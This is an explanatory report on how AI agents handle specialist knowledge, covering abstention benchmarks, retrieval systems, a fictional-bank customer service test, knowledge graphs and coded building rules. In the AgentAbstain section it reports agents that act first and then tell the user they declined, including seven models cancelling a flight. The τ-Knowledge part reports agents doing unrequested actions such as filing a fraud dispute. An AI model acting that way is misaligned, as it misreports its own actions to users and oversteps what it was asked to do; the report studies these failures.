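### Knowing when not to act

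A knowledge test such as AA-Omniscience can show whether a model withholds a doubtful answer, but not whether an agent holds back before sending an email or cancelling a booking. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead with one of them. In one task where the agent should stop, it is asked to confirm that a policy file is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. The file's label gives 2024, but the official register gives 2025.

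An agent gets credit for a pair only if it does the first task and either declines the second or asks for clarification. An agent that chose at random would score at most 25%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should not. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting.

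On the tasks where agents should have abstained, their behaviour divides as follows:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Went ahead without declining | 19.7% |
| Held back but didn't explain or ask | 17.8% |
| Acted, then told the user it had declined | 2.6% |

An agent that acts first and declines afterwards is especially harmful because the user may believe that nothing has happened. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Acting before declining was rare overall, but GPT-5.1 did it in about 10% of the runs where it should have withheld a change. Almost half of all failures were agents that stopped without explaining why, which left the user uninformed but did no direct damage.

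The results suggest that better general ability won't be enough to make models abstain correctly. A model that could do the first task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain correctly on the second. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at abstaining. The newest models Liu and colleagues tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so current models may do better.

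AgentAbstain tests specialist ignorance only indirectly. Its reasons for an agent to stop are missing details, ambiguous or conflicting instructions, contradictory evidence, failed or missing tools, and risky actions. None of these requires the agent to realise that it doesn't know a technical term. An agent could get every pair right and still book a crane for a 20,000-pound air conditioner, because nothing in the request looks incomplete.

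The conflicting versions of the policy file are much closer to specialist work, since they resemble old and new editions of a standard. Contradictory evidence was the hardest category, with an average of only 28% of pairs right. In the categories where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the agents that failed had already seen it in a tool's output and went ahead anyway, so giving them more information might not have helped.

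### Thinking longer and searching more

Working through a problem can help a model recall a fact it has stored but can't reach directly, as Calderon and colleagues found with encyclopaedia facts. It can also expose a contradiction, such as a roof that has apparently held three times its limit. But if a fact is neither stored nor supplied, more reasoning can at most help the agent realise that the fact is missing.

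The evidence that reasoning helps models abstain from unanswerable questions is weak. Liu and colleagues report that neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning solved the problem on AbstentionBench, a 2025 test with 35,000 unanswerable questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) cites other work from 2025 in which training models to reason made them worse at abstaining.

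Their own results on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, show little effect in either direction. Without search, the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B abstained on 52.8% of the unanswerable questions and the reasoning version on 53.3%. When o4-mini could search, raising its reasoning effort from low to high lowered its abstention rate from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions, which could easily be chance.

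The extra effort did cost more. Xie and colleagues measured the cost of each correct response in tokens, and counted a correct abstention as a correct response:

$$\text{tokens per correct response} = \frac{\text{total of } (g + 0.25x + 500s)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question, $g$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $x$ the number it reads, and $s$ the number of searches. o4-mini's cost rose from 517 at low effort to 1,492 at high effort, while its overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

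The study is mainly about needless searching, the opposite of the error made by the legal agents that never opened the law books. Across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of the drop in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell by more than half. The other eight fell by only about 2.5 percentage points on average, so search did considerably more good than harm for most of them.

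Models abstained least on questions that leave out necessary context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state. They handled 22.0% of these correctly with search, down from 27.7% without it. A specialist term with an everyday meaning creates a similar problem. A search for "10-ton load" will return many pages about cranes, and nothing in them will show the agent that it has misunderstood the request.

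Models also abstained more often when the search results included a statement that the answer was unknown. A building file with the entry "weight not recorded" might therefore prevent a made-up weight better than a file that doesn't mention weight.

### Difficult cases that AI gets right

AI models can perform well even in highly specialised fields. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) presented results from MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The panel questions a simulated patient, orders tests and debates the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it diagnosed 83% correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials.

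According to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), there were 304 of these cases, and physicians without reference materials diagnosed only 22% correctly. On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Access to reference works went with better results for the physicians, but they still scored well below the AI system.

The comparison would probably be closer with specialists, who normally handle such cases but did not take part. The patients were also simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish any effect on patients' health. Another 2026 study used real emergency cases, and a reasoning model from OpenAI matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*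 (2026). In one case, the model correctly suggested that a patient's history of lupus explained the symptoms.

Microsoft tried MAI-DxO with models from several companies. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the MAI-DxO panel added to it. The best results came from two general models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that general models fail in specialist fields mainly because they lack specialist knowledge.

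Medicine may suit these models because much of its knowledge is public. Textbooks and journals describe even rare diseases many times, mostly in the same terms. A model has far less chance to learn what "Trademarks" means in one distribution agreement, or what a company's building file leaves out. Some of the journal's cases may also have been in the models' training data, which would make the test easier.

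The diagnostic test also makes it obvious that information is missing, because the system's job is to ask questions and order tests until it can decide. The agent in Texas could also have asked a question, but nothing in the request indicated that it needed to.

The tests are also scored differently, since a diagnosis is a single answer, while a legal memo in Harvey's test has to meet every one of its criteria. The leading legal agents meet about 94% of the individual criteria, higher than MAI-DxO's 83% on diagnoses. The gap between 20.8% in law and 83% in medicine therefore doesn't show that models know less about law than about medicine.

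## Retrieving from a domain's documents

Retrieval means finding passages in a collection and giving them to a model while it works. Researchers call the combination of search and a language model retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. According to *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025), developers first used RAG to fill gaps left by training and later found that it also helps to correct a model's errors, keep its knowledge current and trace an answer to its source.

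### How retrieval works

A retrieval system first splits the documents into passages. The simplest method is to cut the text at a fixed length, such as every 512 tokens, with some overlap between neighbours. This can separate a rule from its exception. In the invented standard K 210, for example, clause 6.2 gives the general width of an escape corridor and clause 6.3 gives the exception. If a cut falls between them, a search may return only clause 6.2, and even an agent that reads it carefully will get the width wrong when the exception applies. Splitting at section headings usually keeps a rule and its exception together.

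When a question arrives, the system compares it with every passage. A word search scores each passage by the words it shares with the question. BM25, the usual formula, gives rare words more weight than common ones. A search by meaning uses an embedding model, which turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, as GloVe does for single words. Texts with related meanings get similar lists, even if they have no words in common.

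Many systems combine the two. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TelcoAI*, describe a search system for mobile network standards that scores a passage $c$ against a question $q$ like this:

$$\text{score}(q, c) = \alpha \cdot \text{meaning}(q, c) + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{words}(q, c)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives meaning and words equal weight.

The system then places the best few passages in the prompt, and the model reads them and answers. A simple system stops there, but an agent can decide that the passages don't contain the answer, write a better query, perhaps using a term from the first results, and search again.

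### Lay questions and technical documents

Suppose a tenant of the property company writes, "The fuse box keeps cutting out." The agent needs the passage in the company's repair manual headed "Nuisance tripping of residual current devices in consumer units". Electricians call a fuse box a consumer unit, and "tripping" means cutting out, but the heading shares no words with the tenant's message. A note for the company's drivers, "Keep a box of spare fuses in the van", shares "keep", "box" and "fuse" with the message if the search ignores word endings.

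With some invented scores, the formula gives:

| Passage | Meaning | Words | Score with α = 0.5 | Score with α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance tripping of residual current devices | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Keep a box of spare fuses in the van | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

With equal weights, the note about the van ranks first. That does little harm if the system returns ten passages, since the right one will probably be among them. It matters more in a large collection, where dozens of passages may mention boxes and fuses.

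Giving more weight to meaning fixes this search but can make others worse. An engineer who asks about reference channel G-FR2-A3-11 needs a passage with that exact name, but the search may return one about the next channel in the series because its meaning is almost the same.

Search by meaning also relies on the embedding model's stored knowledge. The model was probably trained on enough public text to connect "fuse box" with "consumer unit", but it can't have learned that one company calls its fuse boxes "Type C assets". An agent could rewrite the tenant's message in technical language before it searches, but only if it has learned that language.

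### Customer service at a fictional bank

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find and use a company's own documents. Its test, τ-Banking, appeared in March 2026 and uses an invented bank, Rho-Bank, whose rules no model could have learned in training.

Rho-Bank has 698 documents in 21 product categories, about 195,000 tokens in all. Some are for customers and describe accounts, fees and interest rates. Others are internal procedures, such as what to offer someone who wants to close a credit card. Language models wrote most of the text from a structured database of products and their features, and people edited it to suit the tasks.

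In each of the 97 tasks, GPT-5.2 simulates a customer who gradually reveals what they want. The agent starts with 14 tools and none of the bank's business rules. Another 51 tools appear only in the documents, under names such as "close_debit_card_4721". The digits make the names hard to guess, so the agent has to find a tool's name in the documents before it can use the tool. The average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. The agent succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state.

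One task recreates the problem of the outdated edition. The owner of a design studio wants a current account and a savings account, and three of each meet her conditions. The agent has to use the bank's promotions to choose among them. The documents include October promotions, which ended on 12 November, and November promotions, which favour different accounts. The conversation takes place on 14 November, so an agent that relies on an October notice will recommend the wrong account.

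Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked each task and worked through it by hand. Two annotators also read 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made a mistake serious enough to spoil the task.

### What better access to documents changes

Shi and colleagues varied what the agents could read:

| What the agent could read | Success rate | Models with this result |
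|---|---|---|
| No bank documents | about 2% | average of all models |
| All 698 documents, in the prompt | about 12% | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro |
| Whatever it found by searching | 25.5% | GPT-5.2 |
| Exactly the documents the task needs | 39.7% | Claude Opus 4.5 |

The first row shows what agents can do with stored knowledge alone. Two of the 97 tasks check whether an agent avoids making something up when the bank has no information on a subject. Two out of 97 is 2.1%, so the agents probably solved only those two. This doesn't mean that they knew nothing about banking, because the other 95 tasks depend on Rho-Bank's own rules and tool names. A human banker with thirty years' experience would also fail those tasks without the documents.

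In the second row, the agent received every relevant passage along with hundreds of irrelevant ones. GPT-5.2 completed about 12% of the tasks this way, compared with 32.7% when it received only the documents it needed. It did better when it had to search than with the whole knowledge base in its prompt, which suggests that pasting everything in was a poor substitute for retrieval, at least with the models of early 2026.

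To see what searching costs, it is best to compare each model with itself, because the best model with search was not the best with the exact documents:

| Model | Exact documents | Search with commands | Search by meaning | Search by words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 24.7% | 19.6% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3% | 20.6% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 15.7% | 12.9% | 13.7% |
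| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 32.7% | 25.5% | 24.7% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 15.7% | 11.6% | 12.4% | 9.5% |

In the "search with commands" condition, the agent received the documents as files and could list, search and open them with ordinary Unix commands. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 practically tied, with a gap of three runs out of 388 over four attempts at each task. When the agents were given the exact documents, Claude Opus 4.5 was seven points ahead. GPT-5.2 lost little by having to search, and Claude Opus 4.5 made better use of the right documents once it had them.

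Most failures remained even when the agents were given the exact documents they needed. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 75.3% of its attempts when it searched with commands and on 60.3% when it was given the documents. Supplying the documents therefore removed about a fifth of its failures, and about a tenth of GPT-5.2's. These fractions may overstate how much better search would help, because an agent given exactly the right documents also learns which policies matter, which search results wouldn't show.

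In most of the other failures, the knowledge was present but the agent applied it wrongly. A single wrong step can ruin a task, so these failures don't mean that the agents misunderstood most of what they read.

However, *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), which also used the fictional bank, found that poor results from a search by meaning sharply reduced every agent's success. Neither written procedures nor stronger reasoning made up for the wrong documents.

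Search results also depend on which model writes the queries. Using the same embedding model, Claude Opus found 57% of the documents it needed, while GPT-5.2 without reasoning found 28%. Most models got their best results when they searched with commands, although this didn't consistently turn up more of the needed documents. Shi and colleagues think this is because the agents read and combined the text more strategically. Searching with commands was slower, averaging 28.8 commands per task, compared with about ten searches by meaning.

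A bank also needs an agent to succeed every time. Shi and colleagues measured this as pass^4, the probability that an agent completes a task in all of four attempts. The best result with search was 13.4%, from GPT-5.2 using search by meaning. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 26.8% with the exact documents. If every task had been equally hard for it, the figure would have been only about 2.5%:

$$0.397^4 \approx 0.025$$

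Claude Opus 4.5 must therefore have succeeded reliably on some tasks and hardly ever on others. A company that could tell these tasks apart could give the first kind to the agent and the rest to its staff.

### Four kinds of mistake at the bank

Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed attempts and group the explanations. Four patterns cover a little under half of the failures:

| Pattern | Share of failures | Example |
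|---|---|---|
| Searching inefficiently or making assumptions | about 23% | A customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, and the agent considers only credit cards |
| Misjudging how products interact | about 14.5% | The agent recommends a card that raises the interest on savings, although another savings account pays more without it |
| Doing things in the wrong order | about 5% | The agent requests a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending |
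| Trusting the customer too much | about 4% | The agent pays out credits because the customer says the disputes were approved, although the system lists one as under review |

In the credit-limit task, the customer asks the agent to dispute a transaction and request a higher limit. Rho-Bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to get the dispute resolved first. Many agents handled the two requests in the order the customer made them.

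To avoid this mistake, an agent has to read two policies and notice that one affects the other. An agent that submits the request may lack the knowledge because it never opened the credit-limit policy, or it may have read both policies and failed to apply them. The 5% may include both kinds of failure, because Shi and colleagues grouped failures by what went wrong, not by what the agent had read.

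The referral question is closer to a failure to notice missing knowledge. The customer didn't specify a type of account, and the bank's documents cover referral bonuses for several. The agent could have asked which one the customer meant or searched more widely, but it had a plausible reading of the question and so no apparent reason to do either.

### Progress since March 2026

Sierra, which created the test and sells customer service agents, reports newer results in *τ-knowledge* (2026). GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort completed 37.4% of the tasks, up from 25.5% for GPT-5.2. It completed 20.6% of the tasks in all four attempts. Sierra compares that 20.6% with 9.3% at launch, but GPT-5.2 had already reached 13.4% with a different search method.

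Some of the rise may come from a change in the test setup. In March, each agent had one way to search, while in the newer runs each could choose among keyword search, search by meaning and the command line.

GPT-5.5 also wrote fewer and more precise queries than GPT-5.2, averaging 9.1 per task instead of 19.4. Sierra found that weak agents tended to search once at the start and rely on those results, while strong agents searched again whenever the conversation changed, for example when a customer mentioned a medical emergency that might call for a different procedure. Other agents did everything the task required but failed it by also doing something the customer hadn't requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer had only asked for a new card.

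In Artificial Analysis' own runs of the test (*τ³-Banking Benchmark*, 2026), Qwen3.8 Max scored highest with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. All three are well above the 39.7% that Claude Opus 4.5 achieved in March when given the exact documents. The comparison is loose because Artificial Analysis switched to version 1.0.1 of the test on 6 August and updated its grading models at the same time. Still, a rise this large suggests that newer models have become better at applying the documents as well as finding them.

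The ranking may not include even stronger models. Artificial Analysis now classes the test as a legacy evaluation in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a description of its methods, and replaced it in its main index in September.

### Private rules and public specialisms

*Learning on the Job* (2026), which used the bank to test agents with a memory, argues that the bank resembles most real deployments because organisations have knowledge that no model saw in training. This is a good reason to trust the test as a guide to how agents handle private knowledge, such as a company's refund rules or the definitions in its contracts. Agents needed the documents to do the work, and often failed even when they had them.

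Public specialist fields such as medicine and electrical wiring are different, because models' training data includes a great deal about them. If a search misses a passage, the model may fill the gap from stored knowledge. But stored knowledge can also conflict with the documents, for example when a model has learned a 20-amp limit and the current edition gives 32. We can learn little about either situation from the fictional bank.

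It also barely tests how systems handle lay wording. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers don't vary in expertise or use colloquial or regional language, so few of them would say "fuse box" when the system's documents use only "consumer unit".

The documents are tidier than a real company's. They come from a single database, so they rarely contradict each other by accident, whereas a real folder may contain three undated versions of the same policy. But the test makes tools harder to find than a real job needs to, because most appear only in articles, and a company could give its agent a full list.

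### Mobile network standards

Telecom specifications are public, but models recall them poorly, as the TeleTables results showed. TSpec-LLM (2024) collects 30,137 of them, totaling 535 million words, and includes 100 multiple-choice questions. *Telco-DPR* (2024) reports that simple retrieval raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.0, now a very old model, from 46% to 75%.

Ghosh and colleagues built TelcoAI to do better than simple retrieval. It works in several stages:

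1. It splits each specification at its section headings and labels every passage with its release and version. A language model adds written descriptions of tables and diagrams, so that a text search can find them.
2. It breaks a complicated question into up to three simpler ones. An engineer might ask how an interface changed between releases 17 and 18 and again between 18 and 19, which no single passage is likely to answer.
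3. It searches by words and meaning, takes the 40 best passages and discards those from the wrong release. It then keeps the best five.
4. A language model writes the answer from these passages and any diagrams that belong to them.

They tested it on the TSpec-LLM questions and on 41 questions from experts. For the expert questions, they measured recall, the share of the points in the expert's answer that also appeared in the system's answer. All the results below use the same language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2:

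| System | Recall on expert questions | Accuracy on TSpec-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 42% | 67% |
| Simple retrieval | 63% | 82% |
| Chat3GPP, an earlier specialised system | 75% | 92% |
| TelcoAI | 87% | 93% |

Simple retrieval brought a large gain on both tests. The more elaborate stages helped mainly on the expert questions, 40% of which require several documents or a comparison of versions. On TSpec-LLM, where one passage usually contains the answer, TelcoAI was only one point ahead of Chat3GPP.

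Ghosh and colleagues also added the improvements one at a time. Splitting at section headings raised recall the most, from 63% to 72%. Discarding passages from the wrong release added three points, and including diagrams, the last improvement, added five. The gains might have been different in another order, and with only 41 questions, the smallest ones could be due to chance.

Discarding the wrong release directly fixes the wrong-edition error, but only if the question names a release. In the repair case, the surveyor's note asked for a socket without naming an edition of BS 7671, so a filter like TelcoAI's would have had no edition to filter by. The company would have needed a rule that the agent use the edition in force unless told otherwise.

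Recall doesn't fall when a system adds false statements to a correct answer. Ghosh and colleagues measured false statements separately and report a hallucination rate of 5% on questions that need several documents. TelcoAI's better answers take longer, at 11.8 seconds per question compared with 6.8 for simple retrieval.

The language model's own knowledge also seems to have helped. The passages that TelcoAI retrieved contained 83% of the experts' points, but its answers contained 87%. The model may have supplied some of the additional points from memory, since it covered 42% of the experts' points without retrieval, or it may have taken them from the diagrams. It could not have filled such gaps at Rho-Bank.

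Retrieval therefore looks far more effective in telecom than at the bank, probably because finding the right passage solves much more of the problem when the task is to look up a fact than when it is to carry out a procedure. Most TSpec-LLM questions are about one fact, which a model can usually read off the right passage. A customer's request at Rho-Bank requires almost 19 documents on average, and the agent has to combine them, act on them in the right order and avoid doing anything extra.

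### Legal research tools

Publishers of legal databases were among the first to sell AI tools with retrieval to a profession, partly to stop AI from inventing cases. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested such products on more than 200 preregistered legal questions and checked the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42%. Westlaw's tool also hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. These results are now more than two years old, which is too old to guide a choice of product.

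Their definition of hallucination includes falsely claiming that a source supports a statement, so a tool that cites only real cases can still hallucinate. For example, a lawyer might ask whether a landlord must pay for a hotel during repairs. A search finds a decision in which a tenant demanded hotel costs and lost, and the tool cites it as support for the tenant. The search returns this decision because its wording and subject match the question, regardless of who won. Retrieval can stop a tool from inventing a case, but the tool can still misstate what a real case decided.

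Each task in the newer tests based on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark comes with its own folder of documents, so the tests measure reading more than search. They don't show how well the same agents would find the right legal decision in a database of millions.

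## Glossaries, knowledge graphs, coded rules and written procedures

Besides making its documents searchable, a company can restate their contents as definitions, linked facts, program code or step-by-step instructions. People who recommend structured knowledge for agents usually mean one of these four forms. The restated version often adds material, so when an agent does better with it, the cause may be the added material rather than the structure.

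### One rule in four forms

The 2023 edition of the invented standard K 210 requires an escape corridor to be 1,200 mm wide, but allows 900 mm if it serves up to 30 people and 1,100 mm if it serves 31 to 60.

A glossary entry gives the meaning of a term. Here it settles which corridors the rule covers:

> Escape corridor: a corridor that people have to use to reach an exit.

A knowledge graph stores facts as pairs of things joined by a named relation:

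> corridor C2 → serves → office 4
>
> office 4 → holds → 45 people
>
> clause 6.3 → is an exception to → clause 6.2

An ontology lists the types of things and relations that a graph may contain. It might allow a corridor to serve a room but not a clause, so software can reject nonsensical entries.

An executable rule is a piece of program code that works out the answer:

```python
def minimum_width(people):
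    if people <= 30:
        return 900
    if people <= 60:
        return 1100
    return 1200
```

A written procedure explains how to do a job. Developers often call it a skill. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the full text when a task seems to need it:

> Find out which edition of K 210 applies to the project. Count the people in every room the corridor serves. Read clause 6.2, then check whether 6.3 applies. If the drawings don't give the number of people, ask the architect.

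| Form | Fault it mainly repairs | Who builds and maintains it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glossary | Missing definitions | A specialist, often starting from a published vocabulary | The agent uses the wrong entry, or none |
| Graph | Missing links between facts | Specialists design the ontology, and a language model often extracts the facts | The agent matches the wrong entity, or a relation is missing |
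| Executable rule | Knowledge wrongly applied | A programmer and a specialist | Someone mistranslated the rule, or the program gets wrong data |
| Procedure | Missing know-how, or knowledge wrongly applied | People who do the job | It is out of date, or the agent never opens it |

A glossary helps only if the agent consults it, and an agent that takes "low voltage" to mean 12 volts has no reason to look the term up. Software could show the agent the entry whenever the term appears, but it would also do so when a tenant uses the term loosely.

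An agent using a knowledge graph may confuse corridor C2 with corridor C2 in another building. If nobody recorded in the graph that clause 6.3 is an exception to clause 6.2, an agent that follows the links from 6.2 will require 1,200 mm for every corridor.

None of these forms reliably makes an agent notice what it doesn't know, although a written procedure can specify when it should ask, and a gap in a knowledge graph can serve as a warning.

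When a new edition changes a width, someone has to correct every copy of the number. In this example only the code contains the widths. The procedure sends the agent to the clauses, so it stays valid until the clause numbers or the method change.

### Graphs and plain text over the same material

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, compared plain-text search with seven graph systems on American cancer treatment guidelines and on old novels. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers. The scores, out of 100, reflect how closely an answer matches the reference in meaning and in facts:

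| System | Guidelines: facts | Guidelines: reasoning | Novels: facts | Novels: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 64.7 | 58.6 | 60.9 | 42.9 |
| HippoRAG2 | 66.3 | 62.0 | 60.1 | 53.4 |
| LightRAG | 63.3 | 61.3 | 58.6 | 49.1 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 38.6 | 47.0 | 49.3 | 50.9 |

For the guidelines, only one of the seven graph systems beat text search on single-fact questions, and three beat it on questions that combine several facts. The best graph system gained 3.4 points on reasoning about the guidelines and 10.5 on reasoning about the novels.

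Graphs helped less with the better organised material, probably because text search already worked well there. On the reasoning questions, text search found 86% of the necessary evidence in the guidelines but only 64% in the novels.

The systems also differ in how they search and how much text they pass to the model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure. Text search gave the model fewer than 1,000 tokens per question, while one version of Microsoft's system gave it about 40,000. Xiang and colleagues also based their questions on relations extracted from the texts, which may favour graphs.

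Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, come closer to separating structure from content by using one graph in two ways. GPT-4o-mini first extracted facts from every passage in a collection to build the graph. The ordinary system gave a model the three passages that best matched a question. In one variation, the model also received up to eight graph facts from the same sources as those passages, and these facts mostly restated the passages. In the other, the system followed links in the graph to find up to two more passages for the model, without giving it any graph facts.

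The table gives the average accuracy of four inexpensive models. "Bridge" questions need a second Wikipedia article that the question doesn't name, while "comparison" questions name both articles. "Cross-paper" questions combine two computer science papers.

| Questions | Three passages | With graph facts added | With linked passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 48.5% | 50.5% | 65.5% |
| Comparison | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
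| Cross-paper | 73.0% | 76.5% | 86.0% |

Restating the content as graph facts made little difference, helping some models and hurting others. Each set had only 50 questions, so one more right answer raises a model's score by two points. Using the graph to find missing passages helped every model on the bridge and cross-paper questions.

Some of that second gain may come simply from using more passages. Jonah and colleagues didn't test the natural baseline, a system that took five passages from text search. They point out that extra passages hardly helped on the comparison questions, but text search had already found both articles for 86% of those. They also built the cross-paper questions around names in the graph.

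These results suggest that a graph of K 210 would be most useful for leading the agent from clause 6.2 to clause 6.3. Once the agent has both clauses, restating them as linked facts would probably add little. This is an extrapolation, because neither study used industry standards, where exceptions and cross-references matter more than in Wikipedia. A company can also use both methods, and *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025), a controlled comparison on general text, concludes that they shouldn't be treated as alternatives.

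### Deciding whether to answer

*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) uses a graph to help a system recognise that information is missing. In one of the paper's examples, someone who has worked for their employer for fourteen months asks, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The system finds the right law and replies that employees qualify after two years, but doesn't ask how long the person has worked there.

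Baidya built a graph from public question sets about government rules, contracts and Wikipedia articles. The graph includes placeholders for information that is needed to answer a question but isn't in it, such as "pension plan → requires → unknown". Baidya then trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to answer if the graph links the question to an answer, ask the user if a link is missing, and abstain if the graph has nothing on the topic.

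The trained model abstained on 58.1% of the questions where it should have, compared with 13.3% for the best untrained system, which used text search and fixed thresholds. It did much worse at choosing when to ask. In conversations of several turns, it chose the right action only 25.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Baidya attributes this largely to a 512-token limit, which often cut off the earlier turns.

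These figures don't show that the graph helped. Baidya added the graph and the training together, and tested the trained and untrained systems on different questions. Baidya's software also revealed some of the answers when it prepared the data. It removed placeholders from the graph facts given to the model when the correct action was to answer, and added them when the correct action was to ask. A system in real use can't do this, because the correct action isn't known in advance. In the abstract, Baidya also credits the trained model with reducing hallucinations to 33.8%, but that figure is for the untrained system.

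An empty result from the graph was a poor sign that a question had no answer. Baidya's software found no graph facts for 14,386 of about 30,400 answerable questions and dropped those questions from the data. A system that abstained whenever the search found nothing would have refused nearly half of the questions it should have answered.

A non-empty result can also mislead. Asked for Iceland's GDP, the model found that Iceland is in the North Atlantic and is known as the land of fire and ice. The graph contained Iceland but not its GDP, yet the model decided to answer, and the system made up a figure. In another case, a contract stated whether a company could share confidential information with its employees, but the model asked for clarification because of a placeholder left over from a different question about the same text.

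### Building regulations as Python

Madireddy, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling*, had language models translate building regulations into Python. The scripts run inside Revit, design software that stores data about every door, wall and pipe in a building. The system works in four steps:

1. A person gives the model the text of a rule, the software versions and, for most rules, a hint about which parts of the building to examine.
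2. The model writes a script.
3. The person runs it in Revit and sends any error message back to the model, which tries again.
4. The working script lists the parts of the building that pass and fail.

Scripts for 12 rules, mostly from the International Residential Code, ran on a house and an office building, but at least three of the scripts don't seem to match their rules.

Under one rule, the *required exit* must be at least 36 inches wide, but the script checked every door in the house. It marked nine of the 14 as violations, including two less than 16 inches wide that are probably cupboard doors. Under another rule, a home needs one room of at least 120 square feet, while most other rooms need only 70. Madireddy and colleagues describe the script as flagging any room under 120 square feet, so it would reject a legal 90-square-foot bedroom.

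The third mistake could let a violation through. Offices need a supply of outdoor air, in cubic feet per minute, that depends on the number of people and the floor area in square feet:

$$\text{air required} = 5 \times \text{people} + 0.06 \times \text{area}$$

An office of 1,000 square feet with ten people needs 110, made up of 50 for the people and 60 for the floor area. As described, the script checks only the floor-area part, so it would accept 60.

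The study's "success rate" is the share of attempts that produced a script that ran, so none of these mistakes would lower it. On five of the rules, the rate was 76.7% for Grok, 23.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13.2% for ChatGPT 4.0. Today's models would very likely need fewer attempts, but sending back error messages fixes only scripts that crash, and misreading the regulation produces no error message.

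A language model interprets a rule only once, when it translates the rule into code, so the program applies it consistently even if the translation is wrong. If the model writes `people < 60` in the K 210 rule instead of `people <= 60`, the program will require 1,200 mm instead of 1,100 mm for every corridor that serves exactly 60 people, and it will handle all other corridors correctly.

An agent that reads the clause afresh for each of 200 corridors and is right 95% of the time will make about ten mistakes in unpredictable places. A mistake in the program is easier to find, because an engineer can test the program with 30, 31, 60 and 61 people. If nobody runs these tests, the firm will repeat the mistake in every building it checks.

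Even a correct translation needs correct data about the building. *Engineering as Code* (Song, 2026) describes checkers that report a fault wherever a pipe meets a wall, because the building model doesn't record whether the pipe is supposed to pass through. Other checkers recognise an air duct only by its name, so staff may have to rename parts before a check can run.

Song proposes that engineers write their designs as text, specifying what each part is and how it connects to others. A prototype for telecom equipment racks checks such a design against 64 rules in under 200 milliseconds. Written designs remove the need to guess what the designer intended, but designers would have to learn a new language and describe every connection in it.

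### Procedures written by experts and by models

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested written procedures, called skills, on 87 tasks in eight fields. Most of the tasks would take a specialist more than an hour. Each came with one or more skills, which may include scripts and reference files as well as instructions. The skills had to cover a whole class of problems without giving away the answer, and the task instructions never specified which skills to use.

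They tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that connects it to files and tools. Each combination attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, and a program checked the results. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate with skills, 67.3%, up from 51.5% without them.

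| Field | Gain (points) | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
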